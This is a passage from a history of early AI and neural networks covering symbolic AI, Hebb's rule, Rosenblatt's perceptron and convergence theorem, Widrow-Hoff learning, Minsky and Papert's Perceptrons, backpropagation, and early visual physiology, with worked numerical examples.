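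By 1976 Newell and Simon had a more general claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates something if it enables the system to affect that thing or to act in ways that depend on it. If an expression designates a process, the system can carry out that process, as *eval* does with a Lisp program. According to the hypothesis, such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent.

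Newell and Simon presented this hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. They cited the growing range of working programs as evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, and the success of symbolic models in psychology and the lack of specific competitors as evidence that they are necessary. The argument for necessity would weaken if a strong competitor appeared. It is unclear what modern neural networks imply for the hypothesis, because they run on digital computers, which are symbol systems, but much of what they have learned is in their weights and not in expressions that anyone wrote.

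### Perception and common sense

The 1958 theory left out most questions about the senses and movement. The Logic Theorist received its theorems as finished expressions, and the letter p in them stood for nothing outside the computer. A robot has to turn the brightness of points in an image into an expression such as "the cup is on the table". Programmers could not simply write down the rules for this, because people do not know how they recognise a cup.

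Common sense was also difficult to program because everyday rules have so many exceptions. In 1958 McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store facts about the world as logical sentences and decide what to do by inference. One of his examples was a trip to the airport. A rule that someone with a car at home can drive there fails if the car has a flat tyre, the road is closed or a neighbour has borrowed the keys. Each exception needs another rule, which has exceptions of its own. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday skill depends on a background of bodily know-how that nobody can spell out as facts and rules.

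Edward Feigenbaum, Simon's former student, thought that programs needed more knowledge rather than better methods of inference. In the 1970s, when perceptron research was in decline, he promoted expert systems, which programmers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. This worked best in narrow fields where experts could say what they knew. It helped much less with vision or ordinary conversation, which depend mostly on knowledge that people use but cannot state.

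### A learned search and a symbolic check

Newell and Simon described a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. In the Logic Theorist, people wrote both the test and the generator. Mathematicians can now use a trained network to generate candidate proofs and a symbolic program to test them.

One such checker is Lean, a program for mathematics written in a formal language. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and it applies those rules by comparing expressions, as the Logic Theorist did. In Lean, the proof of "p implies p" is

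`fun h => h`

which takes any proof h of p and returns it unchanged.

The network searches for an argument, using what it has learned from examples about which steps are promising. Newell, Shaw and Simon had to write heuristics for choosing steps into their program. The network can produce a convincing argument that contains a mistake, but Lean accepts only valid steps. Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to check that.

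## Machines that learn by adjusting connections

The network that proposes proofs for Lean to check stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Researchers were building machines on this principle several years before the Logic Theorist, and their first learning rule came from psychology. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. In modern notation, the weight of the connection from cell A to cell B changes by

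Δw = η × x_A × x_B

where each x is 1 if that cell fires and 0 if it does not, and η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, ten joint firings raise the weight by 1. The formula is looser than Hebb's wording, because it also strengthens the connection when the two cells fire together by coincidence. Either version provides what the 1943 calculus lacked, because the connection grows by itself and no designer has to foresee the association.

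Hebb needed the rule for a larger theory. Brown (2020) observes in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* that scientists mostly cite Hebb for this rule about strengthening connections, but that the "cell assembly" may be his most important contribution. A cell assembly is a group of cells that excite one another, so that activity circulates among them briefly after the stimulus ends. Hebb thought that this activity gave the connections time to grow, and that an established assembly was the simplest physical form of an image or idea. Because an assembly contains many alternative paths, it could still work after losing some cells.

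### Early tests

In the summer of 1951, Marvin Minsky and the physics student Dean Edmonds built a learning machine at Harvard with a couple of thousand dollars from the US Office of Naval Research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the machine based on interviews with Minsky. It had about 300 vacuum tubes and stored its memory in the positions of forty control knobs, which it turned with motors and clutches. After a signal spread through the randomly wired network, the operator judged the result and gave a reward or punishment, which strengthened or weakened the connections that had just carried the signal.

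Minsky's machine therefore added a teacher to Hebb's rule, but like Turing's P-type, it treated every recently active part the same, whether or not that part had contributed to the result. It learned some tasks but could not recognise an object in different positions, which Minsky thought would take far too many neurons. Because the wiring was random, a few broken parts made little difference, and Minsky doubted that he and Edmonds ever found all the bad connections.

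Farley and Clark moved the experiment to a computer in 1954. They trained simulated networks of up to 128 randomly connected units to distinguish simple patterns.

Nathaniel Rochester's group at IBM tested the cell assembly itself. Their first simulations followed Hebb's original proposal, and no assemblies formed. If a rule can only strengthen connections, stronger connections cause more joint firing, which strengthens them further, until activity spreads everywhere. The group then changed the model using ideas from Hebb's colleague Peter Milner, who wanted cells to inhibit as well as excite one another. Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956), in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, reported that assemblies now formed in an unorganised net, but that they did "not yet act just as the theory requires". Milner (1957) explained that Hebb had tried to use only known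 or highly probable properties of neurons, but that these soon proved inadequate and Hebb had to add special mechanisms.

Hebb's rule has a second problem, which inhibition does not solve. The rule strengthens connections whether or not the output is correct, so if B fires when it should not, the connections that made it fire grow stronger and the mistake becomes more likely.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

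Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, drew on Hebb and the McCulloch–Pitts neuron for the perceptron, which he published in 1958. Its sensory units detect light at points on an artificial retina, its association units each receive signals from a few of these points, and its response units give the answer. Rosenblatt usually chose the connections to the association units at random and then left them fixed. Only the connections from association units to response units changed during learning.

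An association unit might have a threshold of 2, two excitatory connections of +1 and one inhibitory connection of −1. It then fires only if both excitatory points are lit and the inhibitory point is dark. The response unit weighs the outputs of a few hundred such units, each of which detects a small detail of the picture. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) describes what remains to be learned as a model that is linear in its weights, which is why its mathematics is tractable.

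Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I perceptron around the end of the 1950s. The room-sized machine had 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. Each adjustable weight was a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a radio's volume knob, turned by a small electric motor. The machine's random wiring partly reflected what brain scientists then believed about the nervous system's fine structure. It also let Rosenblatt show that a perceptron, unlike a digital computer, did not need a precise wiring plan. He called his machines "extreme simplifications" of the brain.

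The learning rule that made the perceptron famous dates from 1960. As Dehghani points out, the 1958 paper described a different method, closer to reinforcement. Under the later error-correction rule, a teacher shows the machine a pattern and compares the output o with the target t, both 0 or 1. Each weight then changes by

Δw = η (t − o) x

where x is the signal on that connection. If the unit should have fired but did not, its active connections become stronger. If it fired when it should not have, they become weaker. Nothing changes after a correct answer, and inactive connections never change. The threshold moves the opposite way, down by η when the unit should have fired and up by η when it should not.

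A unit with two inputs can learn OR this way. Its weights and threshold start at 0, η is 1, and the teacher presents the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 in turn, over and over. The unit fires when its weighted sum reaches the threshold. It makes five mistakes:

| Mistake | Input | What the unit did | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | fired wrongly | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 01 | failed to fire | 0, 1 | 0 |
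| 3 | 00 | fired wrongly | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | failed to fire | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 00 | fired wrongly | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both weights and the threshold reach 1 without anyone supplying these values. The unit then fires if at least one input is on, and it makes no more mistakes.

### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if some setting of the weights and threshold classifies every training pattern correctly, and each pattern keeps coming back, the error-correction rule will find such a setting after a finite number of mistakes.

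For a unit with two inputs, the four possible input patterns can be plotted as the corners of a square. The unit fires only for corners on one side of a straight line, whose position is set by the weights and threshold. For OR, a line can separate the corner 00 from the other three. Patterns are linearly separable if a line, or a flat surface when there are more inputs, can divide them in this way.

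In 1962 Albert Novikoff published a short proof that also limits the number of mistakes. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives it in modern form. The threshold becomes one more weight, on an input that is always 1, and y is +1 for patterns that should make the unit fire and −1 for the others. The list of weights w starts at 0, and each mistake on a pattern x adds yx to it. Let w* be a list of weights, scaled to length 1, that puts every pattern on the correct side of the boundary, at least a distance γ from it. Let R be the length of the longest pattern.

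1. Each mistake raises the product w·w* by at least γ, so after T mistakes it is at least Tγ.
2. Each mistake raises the squared length of w by at most R², because w was pointing the wrong way for that pattern, or at best sideways. After T mistakes the length is at most R√T.
3. The product w·w* can never exceed the length of w. So Tγ ≤ R√T, which gives T ≤ (R/γ)².

In the OR example, R² is 3 and the largest possible γ is 1/3, so the unit can make at most 27 mistakes, and it made five. When patterns lie very close to the boundary, γ is small and the limit is very large.

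Minsky told a journalist in 1981 that he had not believed the claim at first, and that he had a "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem covers only the patterns used in training, not new ones, and it applies only if those patterns are separable. If they are not, the weights keep changing forever.

### The publicity of 1958

The public heard about the perceptron before anyone had proved a theorem about it or built the Mark I. In July 1958, ONR and Rosenblatt presented the project to the press in Washington with a simulation on an IBM 704. In a test of 100 squares, each on the left or right side of a field, the simulation identified the correct side 97 times. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". *The New Yorker* called the perceptron the first serious rival to the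 human brain.

The demonstration was much more modest than that. A perceptron classifies patterns by how much they overlap on the retina. Squares on the left overlap with other squares on the left, so the task suited it. Rosenblatt acknowledged in his papers that it could not have distinguished squares from triangles if the shapes could appear anywhere in the field.

Rosenblatt blamed newspapers for behaving like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and one Oklahoma headline did announce a Frankenstein monster. But he shared the blame, since in 1959 he called the perceptron the first machine capable of original ideas. Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR, said the agency had welcomed the coverage because it needed public support.

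The attention helped draw dozens of groups into the field. It also annoyed researchers in symbolic AI, one of whom later called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream". Minsky, who had attended the same Bronx high school, argued with him at conferences, and people remembered their quarrels as entertainment. Some later accounts blame Rosenblatt's overselling for the field's decline, but symbolic AI was also oversold, without such obvious harm. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. Charles Rosen, whose robot the article described, thought much of it was rubbish but was pleased with the notoriety.

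### Least mean squares

At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published a different learning rule in 1960, a few months after Rosenblatt's. Widrow said that the two were independent. His artificial neuron, the Adaline, also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but it learns from the sum itself. *A Programmer's Guide to Cascaded Adaptive Combiners* (2026) identifies this as the main difference, since the perceptron calculates its error only after the threshold has turned the sum into 0 or 1. If s is the sum, Widrow and Hoff's rule is

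Δw = η (t − s) x

Suppose that both inputs are 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.3, the target is 1 and η is 0.1. The sum is 0.5, so the error is 0.5, and each weight rises by 0.05. The next sum is 0.6, and the squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16. The rule takes a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error (t − s)² fastest, because the slope of that error with respect to each weight is −2(t − s)x. Larger errors cause larger corrections. When no line can separate the patterns, the weights settle close to the values that minimize the average squared error, if the steps are small. Those values sometimes misclassify a pattern that a perceptron would get right.

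Wiener's wartime predictor had minimised the same quantity, the mean squared error. In the earlier example of a fluctuating signal, the best prediction of the next value x′ was 0.8 times the present value x, and finding the 0.8 required the signal's statistics. The least-mean-squares rule uses only the signal itself. At every step it changes the multiplier h by η(x′ − hx)x, which averages about η(0.8 − h), so h tends to rise when it is below 0.8 and fall when it is above. The weights approach what engineers call the Wiener solution. Widrow knew Wiener's work and drew on it, having studied and taught at MIT, where engineers learned Wiener's filtering theory.

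Widrow's group also replaced the motors with the "memistor", a device about a centimetre long that stored a weight as the thickness of metal plated onto a conductor. Widrow once took an Adaline the size of a small suitcase to Rosenblatt's laboratory and solved a small problem on it. By his account, the Mark I had great trouble with the same problem. He thought its random wiring broke up whatever structure a pattern had, but he could not convince Rosenblatt.

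The Stanford group combined several Adalines, which voted on the answer, into a "Madaline" with 1,000 weights. The largest machine of the period, Minos, had 6,600. Charles Rosen's group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built it for the US Army after Rosenblatt visited them uninvited. In one test, the group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols. It was still making about five errors on each pass through the set when the slide projector broke down.

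### Exclusive-or

"Exactly one of A and B", or XOR for "exclusive or", is the simplest function that a single threshold unit cannot compute. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The four possible inputs require:

1. Neither input on, so the unit must not fire: 0 < θ
2. Only A on, so it must fire: w₁ ≥ θ
3. Only B on, so it must fire: w₂ ≥ θ
4. Both on, so it must not fire: w₁ + w₂ < θ

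Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so this contradicts the fourth inequality and no weights will work. On the square, the two corners where the unit should fire are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

XOR is one of many functions that a threshold unit cannot compute. Such a unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs, but only 104 of the 256 functions of three and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.

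One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, is enough for XOR. The hidden unit has weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it computes AND. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5. It receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2:

| A | B | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
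| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Perceptron researchers knew the limits of a single layer. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins published a review that illustrated them with XOR and recommended several layers as the most attractive remedy. He added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers. The error-correction rule needs a target for every unit it trains, and knowing the network's correct output is not enough to determine the targets for units in those layers.

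### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had worked on learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget, began to study the perceptron's limits together at MIT in about 1963. They published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Rosenblatt's perceptron had a layer of association units, and Minsky and Papert asked how much of the retina each unit must connect to. They called the largest number of points connected to any one unit the perceptron's order. If one unit has to connect to the whole retina, they argued, the machine no longer works by combining simple local observations. Many short histories reduce the book to XOR. *Dissipative Learning* (2026), for example, gives the inability to learn XOR as the notable limitation that the book demonstrated. But XOR is an easier problem, because it requires only one association unit that computes AND.

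Minsky and Papert's clearest result is on parity. The task is to report whether the number of lit points is odd, which for two points is XOR. Suppose that a perceptron can do this for n points, and that each association unit is connected to at most k of them. Parity does not depend on where the lit points are, so averaging the perceptron over every rearrangement of the retina gives another perceptron that works. The sum at its response unit depends only on m, the number of lit points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For example, if there is a unit for every pair of points, together they contribute the number of lit pairs, m(m − 1)/2. As m goes from 0 to n, the answer changes n times, so the sum must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times. Therefore k must be at least n, and some unit must be connected to every point. An association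 unit in the Mark I could be connected to at most 40 of the 400 points.

They also proved that no fixed order is enough to recognise whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, with opposite edges joined, some association units would need to take input from many hundreds of points. When each unit covers only a small circular area, the perceptron fails for the same reason it fails at XOR. An example is a figure made of three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the upper or the lower one. If both links go up, the lower bar is loose, and if both go down, the upper bar is loose. The figure is connected only if one link goes up and the other goes down. No association unit covers both ends, so each end contributes separately to the sum. If both links start up, moving either one down must raise the sum to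 the threshold. Moving both down must then raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily. To test connectedness, it marks one dark point, then that point's dark neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and finally checks whether any dark point is still unmarked. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are no better at these tasks than perceptrons. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two spiral patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Block's reply defends the perceptron well as a model of human vision, but less well as a useful machine.

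All these theorems concern perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with several such layers, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They had no proof that training such networks was impossible or even impractical. They thought it important to find out whether their judgement was right, and acknowledged that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for these networks.

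### Did the book end neural network research?

*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) still repeats the familiar story that the book "abruptly curtailed" optimism about the perceptron. Papert mocked this story in a 1988 essay, available as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. He compared it to a fairy tale in which he had a part, about two sisters, one natural and one artificial.

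The dates do not fit this story well, because two of the three main American projects ended three or four years before the book came out. Widrow recalled that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks of several layers and never succeeded. In the mid-1960s he moved to adaptive antennas, where the least-mean-squares rule worked well with a single layer. Rosen's group at SRI ran into the same problem while its Army money was running out. It hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's former students, to teach its members Lisp, and went on to build Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbolic programs.

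Citation counts also suggest that the change came well before 1969. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, measured the impact of publications in both traditions and found symbolic AI ahead from the early 1960s, though such counts depend on the keywords chosen to represent each side.

Funding explains part of the decline better than the book does. The armed forces paid for both approaches, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, but not on the same scale. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the decade from 1964, and concentrated it on a few centres of symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of ONR told Olazaran that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, while ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract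 larger sums well before the book appeared, because Rosenblatt was not offering large practical benefits. A colleague at Cornell remembered Rosenblatt's grants as much bigger than that, and blamed their disappearance on the Mansfield Amendment, which from 1970 limited military funding to research with direct military relevance. Neither Denicoff nor the colleague attributed Rosenblatt's funding problems to Minsky and Papert.

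However, the criticism had begun long before 1969. Minsky had published some of his main objections in 1961, debated them with Rosenblatt in public, and been a consultant to SRI. Researchers from the period confirmed to Olazaran that these arguments had affected the field by the mid-1960s. Minsky and Papert also wanted to influence the field. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the work, and said they had been partly driven by the thought of money being wasted on neural networks. The two men's later accounts of the book's effect suited the times in which they gave them. In 1981 Minsky was happy to say that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it had put a stop to them. In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert objected that AI researchers had wrongly taken the book as proof that such networks were universally bad.

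Olazaran argues that the growing success of symbolic AI led people to treat a limited result as a general verdict. In a later article, he calls the belief that the book had shown neural networks to be a dead end the "official" interpretation, and argues that this belief helped make the symbolic approach legitimate. He goes too far when he writes that nothing in the book was intrinsically compelling, because the theorem on parity is compelling to anyone who follows the proof. People could reasonably dispute whether parity mattered and whether the pessimism about several layers was justified. On the second question, the perceptron researchers had no working method to set against Minsky and Papert's intuition. The book did little to end earlier projects, which had already stopped, but it probably made new ones much harder to start.

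Rosenblatt, the field's best-known advocate, never gave up on perceptrons. In his last years he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron named after a talking cat in a story by Saki, and he hoped it would see, hear and speak. He died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

Others continued, mostly on their own. Stephen Grossberg developed mathematical theories of neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, and later complained of Minsky and Papert's indifference and hostility. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States independently published networks that store associations with a version of Hebb's rule. The least-mean-squares rule was the most successful, though few of its users would have said they were working on neural networks. Telephone engineers built it into devices that cancel echoes on long-distance calls and into modems, where it corrects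 each line's distortion.

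## Training networks of many layers

The least-mean-squares rule suits an echo canceller because the engineer knows what the output should be, and every adjustable weight feeds that output directly. Hidden units have no known correct output. When the network's answer is wrong, a hidden unit may have been too active or not active enough, or its output may have been right but a later unit weighted it wrongly. Minsky called this difficulty "credit assignment" in the early 1960s.

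Backpropagation finds how a small change in each weight would affect the error, using one run forwards through the network and one calculation backwards. The backward calculation takes about as much computation as the forward run. Testing each weight separately, by changing it slightly and running the network again, would require a million extra runs for every step of learning in a network with a million weights.

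### Two weights in a row

The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input x, one hidden unit and one output unit, joined by the weights w₁ and w₂. Each unit applies the smooth function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to its input s. This function climbs gradually from 0 to 1, and its slope is σ(1 − σ). With h for the hidden unit's output, y for the network's output and d for the target,

h = σ(w₁x)

y = σ(w₂h)

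E = ½(y − d)²

The weight w₂ affects the error E through y, and w₁ affects it through h and then y. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along each path:

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − d) × y(1 − y) × h

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − d) × y(1 − y) × w₂ × h(1 − h) × x

Both lines begin with the same two factors. A program calculates their product once, at the output, and passes it back through w₂ to the hidden unit.

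Suppose that x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and the target is 1. The forward run gives h = 0.622 and y = 0.651. The shared product is −0.349 × 0.227, or about −0.079. Multiplying it by h gives a slope of −0.049 for w₂. Multiplying it by w₂ and by the hidden unit's own slope, 0.235, gives −0.019 for w₁. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. Gradient descent changes each weight by −η times its slope, and with η = 1 the result is:

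| | w₁ | w₂ | h | y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.0610 |
| After one step | 0.519 | 1.049 | 0.627 | 0.659 | 0.0582 |

A hidden unit that feeds several others receives an error signal from each of them, multiplied by the weight of the connection, and adds these signals up. If two later units have signals of 0.1 and −0.3, and the weights leading to them are 2 and 1, the total is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the hidden unit should have been slightly more active. This total takes the place of the missing target. The program can then repeat the calculation for each layer below.

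### Why the all-or-none unit had to go

This method does not work with McCulloch–Pitts neurons. If the hidden unit had a threshold of 1, its input of 0.5 would leave it off, and raising w₁ to 0.519 would change neither the output nor the error. The slope of a step function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. One zero slope in the chain makes the whole product zero, so the weights below it never change.

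Widrow and Hoff had avoided this problem in the Adaline by measuring the error before the threshold. That works for the last unit, but a hidden unit's threshold still lies between its weights and the output. Removing the hidden thresholds makes the second layer redundant, because the output becomes w₂w₁x, which a single weight equal to w₂w₁ could produce. A hidden unit therefore needs a nonlinear function with a usable slope.

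Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, noted that any input-output function with a bounded derivative would work for the units. Wang and Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, add that some researchers also wanted smooth units because real neurons respond in a graded way. A graded output is closer to the firing rate that Adrian measured than to the single impulse that McCulloch and Pitts used in 1943.

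### What the hidden units learned

The 1986 paper's main evidence was what the hidden units came to represent. One task was to decide whether a row of six inputs, each on or off, reads the same in both directions. No single input provides any evidence about this, so a network without hidden units cannot do it. A network with two hidden units learned the task after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. The weights leading to one of them were roughly

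14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

In a symmetrical pattern, the inputs on the left cancelled those on the right, and a small negative bias kept the hidden unit off. The other hidden unit had the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetry turned on one of the two, and that unit switched off the output. The sizes of the weights were roughly in the ratio 4:1:2, which gave each of the eight possible left halves a different total, so only the mirror image on the right could cancel it.

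In a harder task, the network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it completed the other four correctly. Four cases are a very small test, but the weights show why it succeeded. Each person was represented by one of 24 input units, which gave no information about nationality or age. One hidden unit nevertheless learned to distinguish English people from Italian ones, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the hidden units responded the same way to both nationalities, so what the network learned about one family also applied to the other.

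The association units in Rosenblatt's perceptron could not have done this, because their input connections were fixed. Gradient descent has to begin with small random weights, because two hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical corrections and stay identical. It can also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the error worse, although a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely mattered if the network had a few more connections than it needed. They did not think the brain learned this way. The calculation sends error signals backwards through the same weights that carried activity forwards, whereas nerve fibres normally carry impulses in one direction.

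### One method, several inventors

Engineers had used the same mathematics to plan flights. A rocket's setting at one moment affects its position at later moments, and so whether it reaches its target. To find how much each setting contributed to a miss, one can work backwards from the end of the flight. The moments correspond to a network's layers, and the settings to its weights. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces this method to Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived it more simply, using only the chain rule.

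Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, came to the subject from numerical analysis, where he was studying how rounding errors accumulate in a long calculation. His 1970 thesis treats a calculation as a network of elementary steps and works backwards to find how each step affects the result. His algorithm handles any pattern of connections, including sparse ones, and the thesis contains a Fortran program for it. He did not mention neural networks. Programmers now call the method the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and machine-learning software uses it to calculate the slopes.

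In 1967 Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematical engineer, proposed training pattern classifiers by gradient descent, including classifiers with hidden units. In a simulation published in a Japanese book the following year, he and a student trained two layers of a five-layer network to separate patterns that no single threshold unit could separate. In 1969 Minsky and Papert still judged that extending perceptrons to several layers would probably be sterile. Schmidhuber finds it surprising in hindsight that their book discouraged anyone, given how much work on multilayer systems already existed. But little of that work was about perceptrons, and the American perceptron groups had built their machines from threshold units, which have no slope for gradient descent to follow.

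Paul Werbos connected the efficient method with neural networks. In their table of milestones, Wang and Raj credit Werbos alone with introducing backpropagation, in 1974. Schmidhuber calls the 1974 discussion preliminary and dates the first specific application to neural networks to a 1981 paper by Werbos.

The 1986 paper has only four references: Rosenblatt, Minsky and Papert, Yann LeCun's 1985 paper, and a longer chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues. That chapter presents the method as a generalisation of the "delta rule", another name for Widrow's least mean squares rule. These sources document the influence of perceptrons and of Widrow's rule. Rumelhart and colleagues also acknowledged that LeCun and David Parker had independently discovered variants. They did not cite Werbos, Linnainmaa or the control engineers. Such a short list does not prove that they were unaware of this earlier work,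 but no known evidence connects it to the 1986 paper, and independent rediscovery is the most likely explanation. LeCun pointed out the connection with control theory in 1988.

The 1986 work led researchers to adopt backpropagation, which was the most popular way to train multilayer networks by the middle of 1987, according to an *Introduction* to a reprint of the two papers. It was also considerably faster than its main rival, the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off partly at random.

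### Recognising a form anywhere

Backpropagation sets a network's weights but not the arrangement of its units. The arrangement that proved most useful for images came largely from physiology, where researchers had long asked how an animal recognises the same shape in different places.

Pitts and McCulloch (1947), in *How We Know Universals*, proposed two mechanisms. In one, the nervous system makes every shifted or resized copy of a pattern, takes the same measurement of each, and averages the results:

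a = (1/N) Σ f(Tφ)

where φ is the pattern, the sum runs over its N transformations T, and f is the measurement. Take four points in a ring, and let f be 1 if the first two points are both lit and 0 otherwise. The pattern 1100 has four shifted versions, only one of which lights the first two points, so the average is 1/4. It is still 1/4 if the pattern starts out as 0110 or 0011, because the same four versions appear in a different order. The pattern 1010 never lights two neighbours and gives 0. The average thus separates the two forms and ignores their position. A poor choice of f would lose the difference between them. If f registered only whether the first point was lit, both patterns would give 1/2.

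Pitts and McCulloch applied this idea to musical chords. A strip of the auditory cortex is arranged by pitch like a piano keyboard, so transposing a chord slides its pattern along the strip. They suggested that the incoming fibres rise at a slant, so that each level of the cortex receives a copy of the pattern shifted by a different amount. The alpha rhythm, a regular electrical wave in the brain, would then activate one level after another. One set of neurons could measure all the copies in turn, which would take longer but need fewer neurons than measuring them all at once. Physiologists never confirmed this use of the alpha rhythm.

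The other mechanism is negative feedback. If a square appears to one side, the eyes turn until the centre of brightness is in the middle of the view, so the square looks the same wherever it first appeared. Pitts and McCulloch had some evidence for this. The physiologist Julia Apter had applied strychnine, which excites nerve cells, to single points of a cat's superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. When she flashed a diffuse light, the cat looked towards the part of the visual field that corresponded to the treated point.

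Pitts and McCulloch also wanted nets that would keep working if thresholds and connections varied a little, which the 1943 calculus had not required. Aizawa (2012), in *Warren McCulloch's Turn to Cybernetics*, concludes that Pitts made McCulloch's ideas mathematically rigorous in both papers. Dehghani has tested the two mechanisms with modern simulations. Taking the best match among 45 shifted and resized templates, instead of a single template, raised the average match from 0.27 to 0.72. In the feedback version, twelve corrections reduced the error in a shape's position from 0.56 to 0.004.

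### The frog's optic nerve

Twelve years later the two men published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) with Jerome Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. Earlier physiologists had studied the frog's eye with small spots of light and found fibres that responded when a light went on, when it went off, or both. The four researchers suspected that spots were the wrong stimulus. A frog will starve among dead flies because it does not notice food that keeps still, but it will leap at any small object that moves like an insect.

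They placed a frog in front of the hollow side of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. Inside it they attached discs, strips and other objects to small magnets, and moved these about with a larger magnet on the outside. A fine metal electrode recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, or from the places in the brain where the fibres end. The team looked for whatever excited a fibre most, and then varied everything else to see what made no difference. They found four main kinds of fibre:

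| Fibre | Responds strongly to | Width of the area it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | a sharp edge, moving or still | about 2° |
| Convexity | a small dark object that moves, or moves in and stops | about 7° |
| Moving edge | any edge while it moves | about 12° |
| Dimming | a sudden loss of light | about 15° |

Changing the illumination by a factor of 300 made little difference to any of the fibres. When Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, the convexity fibres did not respond. These fibres fired vigorously when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. The team was tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Dehghani thinks this name is misleading unless the conditions for firing are given, since the fibres respond to size, darkness, curvature and movement,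 and not to insects as such.

The four kinds of fibre end in four layers of the frog's brain, and each layer forms a complete map of the retina. The maps lie one above the other, so a brain cell that reaches through all four receives four kinds of information about the same place. The team also cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months for it to grow back. The fibres returned to the correct region and the correct layer.

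Lettvin and colleagues concluded, for the frog only, that the eye sends the brain information it has already partly interpreted. They wrote that the 1947 paper had "set the question", although their results made the kind of resizing it described unlikely in a frog. They also thanked Oliver Selfridge, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, because his experiments with pattern-recognising machines had "helped drive us to this work", which shows that research on machines influenced physiology in this case.

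### From the cat's cortex to the neocognitron

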